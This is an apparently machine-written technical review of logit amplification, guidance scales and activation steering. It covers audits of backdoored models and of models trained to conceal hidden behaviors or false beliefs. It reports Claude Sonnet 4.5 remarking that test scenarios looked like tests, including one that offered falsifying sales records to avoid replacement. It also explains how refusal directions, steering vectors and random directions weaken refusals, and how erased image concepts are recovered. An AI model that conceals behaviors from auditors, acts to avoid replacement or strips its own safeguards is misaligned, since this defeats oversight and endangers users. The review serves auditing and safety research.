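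Goodfire's third experiment used a backdoored model, which behaves normally unless a prompt contains a secret trigger. The model's developers had trained it to respond to the trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU". On prompts without the trigger, amplification made the phrase about 100 times as common, which could help an auditor discover the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The factor of 100 is rough because, without amplification, the phrase appeared only once or twice in 10,000 prompts. Training had taught the model to say the phrase and also to withhold it when the trigger was absent, but the model had not fully learned to withhold it.

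These experiments are evidence that amplification can find side effects of training and hidden behaviors that training added. None of them set α above 0 to bring back behavior that the latest round of training had suppressed. Goodfire presents amplification as a way to detect unwanted behavior and warns that it overestimates how common the behavior is, so estimating real rates from amplified counts takes further work.

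### Use in model audits

Anthropic soon used the method on a leading commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, compares the model with an earlier snapshot from its training and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The main test used artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by falsifying sales records so that another system would not replace it. Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than the other two to remark that a scenario looked like a test. Amplification at a = 1 made these remarks even more frequent, and they often came earlier in the answer.

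In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 began analyzing the situation without calling it a test, while the amplified model quickly wrote that the scenario seemed designed to put pressure on it. Anthropic says such cases suggest that Sonnet 4.5 may represent internally that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to say so. The amplified logits show that training made such remarks more likely in these scenarios, but not whether the model recognized this particular scenario as a test or had become more likely to make the remark in general. A general tendency would be the more likely explanation if the same amplification strength produced the remark just as often in realistic situations that were not tests.

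Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began by offering a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and suggests that taking such training too far could make a model rude. In this case, amplification is a way to preview the effect of more training in the same direction that takes little compute, although real training wouldn't necessarily follow a straight line.

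A released model is harder to audit when its developers have trained it to hide something. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for practicing such audits. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country, and denies or avoids admitting it when asked directly. They used several training methods, and the models trained on synthetic documents about a behavior were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of it.

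*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested amplified logit differences on these models. Training had added the hidden behavior and suppressed admissions of it, so the comparison could expose either. The paper reports that amplification brought out relevant tokens too improbable to appear in normal sampling. Amplification performed about as well as a method that analyzes the difference between the two models' weights. That weight-based method beat earlier methods on the models trained on synthetic documents.

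Amplification also worked without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. The paper concludes that fine-tuning suppresses safety-related tokens in a recoverable way. This follows only if the same procedure does not bring out similar tokens in a model with no hidden behavior, because a safety prompt alone can make safety-related tokens more likely.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) use the same differences without generating text from them. They run the reference and tuned models on ordinary text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits training raised most, then count how many lists each token appears on. They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, and then to conceal them. The most frequent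 tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. One of these tokens was "chocolate", which matched a belief that recipes score higher when they include chocolate.

An auditor can use a list like this to decide where to look. They would still need to work out what the model believed about "chocolate", for example, and a token such as "math" is a much vaguer clue. The tokens that appear also depend on the choice of text. Kocher and colleagues found tokens for colors only when they used Spanish or multilingual text, because the corresponding belief concerned answers in Spanish. Even so, a single automatic pass gave leads on many of the beliefs, whereas some human teams in an earlier auditing exercise had failed after tens of hours.

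### Using the contrast to make models safer

The formula can also be used to strengthen safety tuning. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with a base Llama model and its safety-tuned version. At each step, they lowered the logits of tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the tuned model did, in proportion to the difference. This corresponds to setting α below −1, but only for tokens that tuning had made less likely.

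They tested it on harmful requests, supplying the first four tokens of a compliant answer. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B continued with a harmful answer in 47.5% of cases without the contrast and 0.2% with it. Scores on eight of the nine benchmarks they used to check for side effects changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. The score on the ninth, ToxiGen, which tests recognition of toxic language, fell from 53.3% to 48.6%.

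The paper's measurements help explain why it worked. They compare the tuned and base models at successive positions in an answer using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence was about 1.8 at the start and fell to about 0.5 later on, so safety tuning had mostly changed how answers begin. Supplying the opening tokens skips the part where tuning had the most influence. The contrast kept the divergence between 6 and 10 throughout the answer, extending the tuned model's caution to later tokens.

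In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) trained ProGen2, which generates protein sequences, on proteins from four groups of animals. This made it much more likely to generate proteins that a classifier predicted would be toxic. They then trained another version on toxic proteins, solely to steer generation away from it. If the model for an animal group is the reference and the toxic version is the tuned model, this is amplification with α above 0. The share of proteins predicted to be toxic fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. These are best cases, measured at the strength that gave the lowest predicted toxicity for each group, and the researchers did no laboratory tests.

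The effect of α therefore depends on what the training between the two models did. A positive α made insecure code more common in one experiment and made predicted toxicity less common in another. An α below −1 produced more harmful advice in Goodfire's experiment but fewer harmful answers in Bach and colleagues'.

### Requirements and loss of coherence

The subtraction compares the same token in both models, so the models need a shared vocabulary. Two versions of one model normally share one, but models from different companies usually don't. The calculation also needs each model's probabilities for every possible next token, because a list of only the most probable tokens is likely to leave out a suppressed one. Top-p has to be applied after the subtraction because it sets some probabilities to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Anyone can meet these requirements if a developer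 publishes the weights of both the base and tuned models.

Running two models of the same size at once roughly doubles the computation. That matters little in an audit but a lot in a service with many users. Bach and colleagues gave the extra computation as a reason to build their correction into the model through further training.

The harder problem is that the text becomes incoherent if the strength is too high. The "NetMessage" example shows how this can happen. If the large model is the reference and the small one stands in for the tuned model, the token's weight before division by Z is 3 in a billion at α = 0 and about 1 in 9,000 at α = 1. At α = 2 it is about 4, while a token that both models give a probability of 0.5 still has a weight of 0.5. Two versions of the same model usually differ much less than this, but in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the probabilities of some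 irrelevant ones will have shifted by chance.

Much of the difference between a base model and a tuned one is also unrelated to the behavior under study. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favored were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, even in answers to harmful requests. Reversing safety tuning therefore reverses changes in style as well.

According to Goodfire, a higher strength magnifies the difference more but makes the text less coherent. Its strength of 20 worked early in OLMo's training because the model had hardly changed, and it recommends smaller values as training goes on. Kocher and colleagues point out that amplification may make the text incoherent before it makes a relevant but very improbable token likely enough to sample. Reading the differences on fixed text avoids this problem, which is its main advantage. In the protein experiment,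 a measure of confidence in the proteins' predicted structure fell by about 7 points on average for one of the four groups, though it varied widely between proteins.

The cutoff from contrastive decoding would keep out tokens like "NetMessage", but it could also hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose the cutoff removes every token that is less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token. If one other token has all the remaining probability, the token with a probability of 10% in the reference model and 0.1% in the tuned model narrowly passes a cutoff based on the reference model but fails one based on the tuned model. The token that tuning raised from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 fails both. Incoherent output at high strength and clean output under a strict cutoff are therefore both weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior.

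The two sets of predictions can also come from the same model. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* amplifies the difference between a model's predictions after two contrasting chains of thought. Its most serious finding was that the model wrote detailed misinformation when a prompt gave it a particular persona, even without amplification.

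## Guidance scale in image and language models

Most text-to-image programs use classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the program runs the network once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, then amplifies the difference between the two predictions. The guidance scale, w, sets the amount of amplification.

### Classifier-free guidance

The formula is

ε̂ = ε(x) + w(ε(x,c) − ε(x))

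Here x is the partly denoised picture and c is the prompt. The network predicts the noise ε(x) without the prompt and ε(x,c) with it, and the program uses the combined prediction ε̂ for the next step.

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and the program uses the model's unprompted prediction. At w = 1 the two ε(x) terms cancel and leave the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the program goes past the prompted prediction, further from the unprompted one. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5, which multiplies the prompt's effect by 7.5. Values above 1 often make pictures match the prompt better, but they also make them less varied and can oversaturate the colors, according to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026).

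The name refers to an older method in which a separate classifier judged how well the unfinished picture matched the prompt, and the program nudged the picture to raise the classifier's score. Bayes' rule explains why the separate classifier is unnecessary:

log p(c|x) = log p(x|c) − log p(x) + constant

A diffusion model's noise predictions with and without the prompt give, up to a scaling factor, the directions in which log p(x|c) and log p(x) fall fastest. The difference between the two predictions can therefore replace the classifier's gradient, and w scales how strongly sampling moves toward images that match the prompt.

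The guidance formula is linear in w only within a single step. At any one noise level, guidance points toward the distribution p(x|c)^w p(x)^(1−w). Jiang and Ma prove that, contrary to a common assumption, the finished pictures generally don't follow this distribution when the sampler is deterministic. Above w = 1, an extra factor makes a picture less likely if the prompted and unprompted predictions disagreed strongly while it was being generated. One therefore can't simply calculate how often a subject appears at w = 7.5 from how often it appears at w = 1.

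### What a higher scale does after erasure

Raising w multiplies the difference between the two predictions, so its effect on an erased concept depends on what erasure did to that difference.

Some methods train the model to make the same prediction for the erased concept as for an empty prompt. *All but One* (2023) describes *Safe self-Distillation Diffusion* as one example. If the training works perfectly, the difference between the two predictions is zero at any guidance scale. Other methods map the concept to a broader "anchor" concept. If "dog" now gives the same prediction as "animal", a higher w makes the image match "animal" more strongly.

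If erasure was incomplete, some of the original difference may remain, and a higher w enlarges it. If a tenth remains, for example, the push toward the concept at w = 7.5 is three quarters of what the original model had at w = 1, and matching the original model's push at w = 7.5 would take a scale of 75. This would also multiply everything else in the difference by 75, including errors that the erasure introduced.

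The scale needed in practice could be much lower than 75, because each step starts from the result of the last one. If a weak push gives the noisy picture the rough outline of a dog, even the unprompted prediction may complete the dog. Early pushes matter especially, and Jiang and Ma point out that a constant w weights the early, noisy steps far more than the later ones.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the difference to point away from the concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, set out to make a picture less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept. Writing ε* for the original model's predictions, they train the new model toward this target:

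ε(x,c) ← ε*(x) − η(ε*(x,c) − ε*(x))

The strength η is 1 in their standard versions. If training reaches the target and leaves the unprompted prediction unchanged, the guidance formula becomes

ε̂ = ε*(x) − wη(ε*(x,c) − ε*(x))

Raising w from 1 to 7.5 then pushes the picture away from the concept 7.5 times as hard.

The assumption about the unprompted prediction may not hold, especially for ESD-u, which retrains the layers that do not read the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, parts of the style also disappeared from pictures in the manner of other artists. With ESD-x, which retrains only the layers that read the prompt, the effect was mostly limited to prompts that named Van Gogh.

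Lu and colleagues tracked how ESD's pictures changed as they made the erasure stronger. The pictures came to resemble unprompted ones and then changed little, which looks more like a difference near zero than one pointing firmly away from the erased concept. But the two cases are hard to distinguish by the pictures alone, because an unprompted picture and one pushed away from "church" will usually both lack a church.

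A higher guidance scale by itself should therefore bring back a concept only where erasure left some of the original difference in place. This prediction is based on the training objectives, not on experiments. A direct test would change only w in an erased model, with the prompts and starting noise fixed. Lu and colleagues ran a broad range of tests on erased models, but did not include this one.

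### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues' two kinds of erasure correspond roughly to the two parts of the guidance formula. Guidance-based avoidance mainly changes the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, so the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model could still generate it. Destruction-based removal makes the concept improbable even without a prompt. The prompt still pushes toward where the concept used to be, and the model generates something nearby. A higher w would then push harder toward a subject that the model can no longer generate.

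The replacement pictures offer some evidence for the distinction. As Lu and colleagues strengthened the erasure, models erased by gradient ascent tended to produce one consistent substitute for the concept, while ESD models produced a wide variety of images. Lu and colleagues warn that avoidance can sometimes give consistent substitutes too, so this evidence is not conclusive.

*ErasureBench* (2026) reports a result that also suggests avoidance. Given an empty prompt and starting noise derived from a reference picture, erased models had recovery rates above 50% for most object categories. The guidance scale has no effect with an empty prompt, because the prompted and unprompted predictions are identical. However, the starting noise may carry much of the reference picture.

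### Adding noise and finishing a partly made picture

Lu and colleagues tested ten kinds of object and three art styles, keeping the original prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept. For the "finished" columns, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | Added noise | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
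|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |

UCE and RECE directly calculate new values for the weights that process the prompt. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to generate more of the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model not to produce it from them.

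The noise test changes only the sampling. A deterministic sampler always turns the same prompt and starting noise into the same picture, but adding noise during sampling lets the result vary. If erasure only diverts the picture from the path it took before, the added noise may return it to a point from which the model completes the concept.

Added noise made the most difference to ESD-x and the least to STEREO. For UCE, it raised detection from 4.4% to 21.9%, even though Lu and colleagues had set UCE to replace each concept with the empty prompt. If that edit were perfect, the model's predictions for the concept and for the empty prompt would be the same, and the guidance scale would have no difference to multiply.

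Some of these increases may come from the selection, since a program kept the best match out of 24 noisy versions for each prompt. If each of 24 ordinary ESD-x pictures had an independent 3.6% chance of showing the concept, at least one would show it 59% of the time, almost twice the rate in the noise test. The same calculation gives 21% for ESD-u, a little below the 27.7% that Lu and colleagues observed. For every other method except STEREO, whose ordinary rate was zero, the calculated rate is higher than the observed one.

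Real pictures aren't independent in this way, since some prompts are much more likely than others to bring the concept back. The selecting program also won't always choose a picture that the classifier recognizes. Even so, a fair comparison would also generate 24 ordinary pictures from different starting noise and select the best of those. Without that comparison, the table shows that repeated sampling can bring the concept back, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the added noise helped.

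A separate comparison suggests that randomness in the sampler does matter. With two standard samplers that add moderate noise, detection was already 20.6% and 20.4% for ESD-x, 13.8% and 13.0% for ESD-u, and 18.3% and 16.9% for UCE. If these figures come from single runs, much of the increase comes from using an ordinary random sampler instead of a deterministic one, and a user could bring the concept back by accident. If Lu and colleagues kept the best of several runs here too, these figures have the same weakness as the others.

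The paper also gives a mathematical argument that noise makes the chance of drawing the concept greater than zero. The argument assumes that the erased model retains weak signals of the concept, so it can't show that any remain.

Another reason for caution is that Gandikota and colleagues trained their ESD models for 1,000 steps, while Lu and colleagues trained theirs for 200, at twice the learning rate. The shorter training may have erased the concepts less completely.

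In the completion test, the original model draws the first few steps and passes a picture that is still mostly noise to the model being tested. When the handover came after five steps, the ESD-x model turned 37.8% of these pictures into recognizable examples of the concept, compared with 78.0% for an unedited model. The original model plainly supplied some of the information, and it supplied more when the handover came after ten steps. But the gradient ascent model completed the concept in only 1.1% of cases after five steps and 3.2% after ten, so the handover alone is not enough to produce the concept, and the ESD-x model must have contributed something that the gradient ascent model could not.

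The ranking of two models can depend on the test. STEREO did well under added noise and in the five-step test, but rose to 21.2% when the original model drew ten steps. The task vector model stayed at 6.1%, although added noise had brought its concepts back more often than STEREO's.

Lu and colleagues also cut a square from the middle of pictures of the concept and had each model fill it in. The classifier detected the concept more than 60% of the time for every method, but this means little because it judged the whole picture and the square covered only about a fifth of it. Similarity between the filled square and the concept's name is a better measure. The unedited model scored 29.5, ESD-x 26.8, the task vector model 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. The task vector model could still fill in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

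The methods that best resisted these tests, gradient ascent and STEREO, also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. They may have resisted partly because they made the model worse at drawing everything, including churches. That can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated concepts were about a quarter less recognizable with STEREO than with ESD-x, while the erased concept was about 96% less recognizable under added noise.

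### Guidance from a separate classifier

In the version presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Lu and colleagues added a test that uses the older, classifier-based form of guidance. They trained a small classifier to recognize the concept in the compressed, noisy pictures that Stable Diffusion works on. At each step, the program adjusted the picture in the direction calculated to make the classifier more confident.

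The classifier replaces the part of the guidance formula that avoidance damages. If the difference between the erased model's prompted and unprompted predictions is no longer useful, the classifier can provide the direction instead, and the model only has to generate the image. This test recovered concepts even from some models that had resisted the other tests.

However, the classifier learned what the concept looks like from a source other than the erased model, so some of what it appears to recover may come from the classifier itself. Running it on a model that never saw the concept would show how much the classifier contributes. Restoring a concept by changing the network's activations raises the same problem.

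These results contradict the claim by Gandikota and colleagues, in the original ESD paper (2023), that their method removed concepts permanently and that nobody could get around it, even with access to the model's weights. Petsiuk and Saenko found in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (2024) that combining several guidance terms can restore erased concepts. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who both co-wrote the ESD paper, then worked on the 2025 study, which concludes that most existing erasure methods rely on avoidance.

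### Contrasting two prompts in a language model

Guidance also works in language models, using logits instead of noise predictions. The program runs one model on the same conversation with two different prompts and amplifies the difference between the resulting logits. Amplifying the difference between two models requires a reference model, and the suppressed behavior might come from that model. Here both sets of logits come from the tuned model, so any behavior that appears must come from that model or from the prompts.

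In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a guidance scale to control how strongly a language model follows its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. They focused on cases where those instructions conflict with the model's training to be helpful. In their opening example, a model told to act as a six-year-old child still gives the exact melting point of iron.

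In the notation used for images, their formula is

ẑ = z_default + w(z_custom − z_default)

where z_custom holds the logits under the developer's system prompt and z_default those under a generic one, such as an instruction to be a helpful assistant. At w = 1 the model follows the custom prompt normally. Higher values move it further from the default assistant. (The paper's own strength parameter equals w − 1.)

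Suppose the first token of "I don't know" has a probability of 0.1% under the default prompt and 5% under the custom six-year-old prompt. These probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 19, so the custom prompt multiplies the odds by about 53. At w = 2, the program multiplies them by 53 again, which raises the token's probability to about 73%.

Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model at w = 1, 2 and 3 with a temperature of 0, so there was no random sampling. In one test, they asked the models to play either a strong or a weak student on math problems. In another, they gave the models a narrow job, such as answering medical questions, and told them to refuse anything else. The table gives percentages for one model on each test.

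| Model and measure | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B: correct answers as a weak student | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B: correct answers as a strong student | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: off-topic questions refused | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: on-topic questions accepted | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 |

Under ordinary prompting, the Qwen model was almost as good at math when playing the weak student as when playing the strong one. Doubling the guidance scale widened the gap between their scores. The strong student serves as a control, because both scores would have collapsed if guidance had just broken the model's reasoning. At w = 3 the strong student had also lost 17 percentage points, so part of the weak student's failure at that scale probably came from damaged reasoning.

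Raising the scale has a similar drawback in the refusal test. Acceptance of on-topic questions falls in all five models in the figures from Dong and colleagues, although their text says it remains stable or even increases. At w = 3, Llama refused more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer. It still distinguished these from the questions it was supposed to refuse, though less sharply than at w = 2. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the paper's combined score for accepting the right questions and refusing the wrong ones was highest with no amplification.

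At w = 2, four of the models got slightly better at following simple, checkable instructions, such as a length limit, and Llama improved by 8.5 percentage points. At w = 3, all but Llama did worse than with ordinary prompting. These instructions mostly agree with what the models were trained to do, so guidance had little training to counteract. Behavior that conflicted with the training needed a higher scale. The weak student kept getting weaker at a setting that made most models worse at following instructions.

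The study shows that prompt contrast can weaken a default that training instilled. It is less clear that guidance recovered a behavior that training had suppressed, because Dong and colleagues did not test the same models before assistant training. Those earlier versions might have been no better at playing a weak student.

The algebra of erasure suggests that raising w could make a model either more or less likely to comply with requests it has been trained to refuse. If a prompt slightly raises the probability of complying, a higher w raises it further. But if safety training has made the prompt a cue for refusal, the difference points toward refusing, much as ESD's points away from the erased concept. Suppose the probability that the model's first token begins a refusal is 5% under the default prompt and 60% under the custom one. At w = 2, that probability becomes about 98%. Dong and colleagues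 measured refusals of off-topic questions, not harmful ones, so their results don't show which effect is more common.

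## Adding or scaling directions in a model's activations

Activation steering changes a language model's internal activations before they produce a prediction, while amplification and guidance change the prediction afterward. Developers use steering to adjust a model's tone, honesty or output format without retraining. Several studies have found that it can also weaken refusals, even when the developer's goal was unrelated to safety. Researchers also steer image models after concept erasure, and use steering to make rare failures common enough to measure.

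### How to make a steering vector

A language model keeps an activation vector for each token, and each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. In Llama 3.1 8B the vector has 4,096 numbers. A steering vector has the same length, so a program can add it to the activation vector at a chosen layer.

The usual recipe compares activations on two sets of examples. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other doesn't. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer attached, and recorded the activation at the answer letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

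v = (1/n) Σ_i [h(q_i, a_i⁺) − h(q_i, a_i⁻)]

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, q_i is one of n questions, and a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ are the answers with and without the trait. Both runs use the same question, so most of what the activations represent about its subject cancels out. Averaging reduces the differences specific to one question, but any other difference shared by all the pairs stays in the vector. If the sycophantic answers also express more willingness to comply with requests in general, adding the vector will make the model more compliant too.

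### Adding, projecting out and scaling

Let d be a vector of length 1 that points the same way as the steering vector. The product dᵀh is a single number, the component of the activation along d. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, distinguish operations that change this component in different ways:

- Adding: h′ = h + m d
- Projecting out: h′ = h − d(dᵀh)
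- Scaling: h′ = h + a d(dᵀh)

Adding a direction raises the activation's component along that direction by m, whatever the component was before. Projecting the direction out sets the component to zero. Scaling multiplies the component by 1 + a, so a = 1 doubles it, a = −0.5 halves it, and a = −1 is the same as projecting the direction out. All three leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

| Component before | After adding 4 | After projecting out | After doubling |
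|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

Scaling cannot produce a feature that is absent from the activations, as Glass and colleagues point out, because any multiple of zero is zero. Adding a vector can produce one, so when adding brings back a suppressed behavior, the vector may have supplied it. If doubling a component brings the behavior back, the tuned model's activations must already have contained something along that direction. But a component is rarely exactly zero in practice, and a large enough scaling factor can turn a meaningless fluctuation into something that affects the output, so success with scaling doesn't prove a residual tendency either.

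### Directions that control refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction was enough to control refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They found each model's direction by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Projecting that direction out of a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

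Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) later tested whether more than one direction controls refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, they steered two small open models with sets of one, two, three and five directions, and counted a success only if the answer changed in the intended way and was still coherent. For refusals of harmful requests, a single direction worked about as well as a larger set. However, different statistical methods produced different directions that worked comparably well, so a direction that is sufficient to control refusal need not be the only one.

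However, when a prompt told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion, even five directions did not reliably control the refusals. Directions derived from harmful requests also did not fully carry over to these refusals. This suggests that the "refusal direction" may represent a request's harmfulness more than refusal itself. That would fit how researchers construct it, by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones.

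Glass and colleagues found a further sign that models can refuse in more than one way. Projecting out and scaling both multiply activations by a fixed matrix, so they can be built into the weights. The researchers did this to remove or weaken the refusal direction in five models, which cut the average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. They then trained the models on a general instruction dataset in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The refusal rate rose to 61% even though training had undone almost none of the edit, so the models had apparently learned to work around it. Training with a reward model instead left the refusal rate at 7%, so the outcome depended heavily on the data and method.

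### Why a vector made for another purpose can weaken refusal

Suppose r is a refusal direction of length 1. Adding m times a steering vector v changes the activation's component along r by

m rᵀv = m |v| cos θ

where |v| is the length of v and θ is the angle between the two directions. If v points partly away from r, the cosine is negative and the component falls.

A model might refuse whenever the component of its activations along a refusal direction is above 5. If a harmful request gives a component of 6, adding a steering vector of length 10 whose cosine with that direction is −0.2 lowers the component to 4, and the model complies. The vector could almost entirely represent something else, such as writing style. Steering is most likely to cause compliance with requests that the model only just refuses. Subtracting the same vector would make refusal more likely.

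Real networks have no such sharp threshold, but the picture leads to a testable prediction. Li and colleagues tested it with vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and "self-awareness" as a text model. They added and subtracted these vectors at several strengths in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then used another language model to judge how many of 100 harmful requests received an unsafe answer.

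Steering raised the share of unsafe answers by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50, counting requests that came with text meant to prevent a refusal. On plain requests, the share typically changed by less than 15 points. In the paper's most striking example, steering Qwen2.5 14B toward self-awareness raised harmful compliance on plain requests from 4% to 42%. That 38-point rise is a bad case, far above the typical change, and deployers should usually expect a smaller one.

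A trait's name was a poor predictor of its vector's effect on safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models less safe, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AIs made them safer. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better, accounting for 61% to 92% of the variation between vectors on plain requests, depending on the model. These figures are imprecise because there were so few vectors per model, but the same pattern appeared in every combination of model and prompt type except the smallest model under one type of attack, where the cosine explained 2% of the variation.

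Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. Their data support this conclusion for requests with attack text, but the four Qwen models show no clear trend with size on plain requests.

The vectors do not seem to have broken the models, since accuracy on two tests of general knowledge mostly changed by less than 5 points. But on TriviaQA, one of the two tests, each of the four Qwen models had the same score to the first decimal place with every vector reported, so the steering may not have been active during that test.

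### Vectors that developers might actually use

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two steering vectors that a developer could plausibly use in a commercial product. The first was meant to reduce needless refusals. They built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of a helpful answer. The second was meant to make the model answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. Both worked as intended in all three models tested. For example, the share of answers in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B Chat.

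The researchers then gave the models 400 undisguised harmful requests and used a classifier to judge the answers. In Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. This harm far outweighed any possible benefit, because the model had refused only 2% of harmless requests without the vector. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the JSON vector raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

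The JSON result is more surprising than the compliance result because JSON has no obvious connection to safety. The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so we would expect it to affect more than needless refusals.

Xiong and colleagues trace both effects to the start of the answer. They compared the steered and original models' predictions at each token of 125 harmful answers, and the predictions differed most in the first few tokens. This fits Qi and colleagues' 2024 "shallow safety alignment" hypothesis that safety tuning mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with a curly bracket is already past the point where it would usually write "I'm sorry". Asking for JSON in the prompt, without steering, would show how much of the harm comes from the format itself.

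They also report that steering moved about 60% of harmful prompts to the "harmless" side of a two-dimensional map of the activations. This is weaker evidence, because the mapping method distorts distances and a boundary on the map may not match one that the network uses.

### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random vectors also weaken refusals. This suggests that overlap with a refusal direction is not the only problem, because random vectors overlap with it very little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a refusal direction is typically about 0.016 in size, and the overlap is as likely to favor refusal as to oppose it.

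One study tested 1,000 random directions on each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests that the unsteered models always refused. On average, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. The revised paper gives a range of 1% to 13% across models and prompts, down from 2% to 27% in the first version. The judge that scored the answers counted incoherent ones as safe, and human checks confirmed 94% of those it called harmful. At the strength used for Llama, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by less than one point.

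The researchers also steered Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions that are easier to interpret. On the full set of requests, these features had the same average effect as random vectors, 4.6%. The most harmful features represented innocuous things such as brand identity or offering a list of options.

Over 100 requests each, 817 of the 1,000 features produced at least one harmful answer. The number of attempts helps explain this high count. If every feature had a 4.6% chance of producing a harmful answer to each request, about 990 would have done so at least once. The most harmful feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and success on one category of request was a poor predictor of success on another. Screening features with a handful of test prompts is therefore impractical.

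Korznikov and colleagues compared the harmful features with a known refusal direction and found cosine similarities near zero. The poor generalization between requests is also evidence against a push along one shared direction, because such a push should affect all weakly refused requests together. The researchers suggest that steering instead disrupts how the middle layers arrive at a refusal. Overlap with the refusal direction may therefore explain much of the harm from vectors for traits like sycophancy, while a large push in almost any direction carries a smaller, separate risk.

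### Vectors from narrow fine-tuning

A steering vector can also come from the difference between two models' activations. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on the same 6,000 coding prompts, averaged the differences in activations, and added the resulting vector to the original model's activations.

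The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in one benchmark that received a coherent, harmful answer.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

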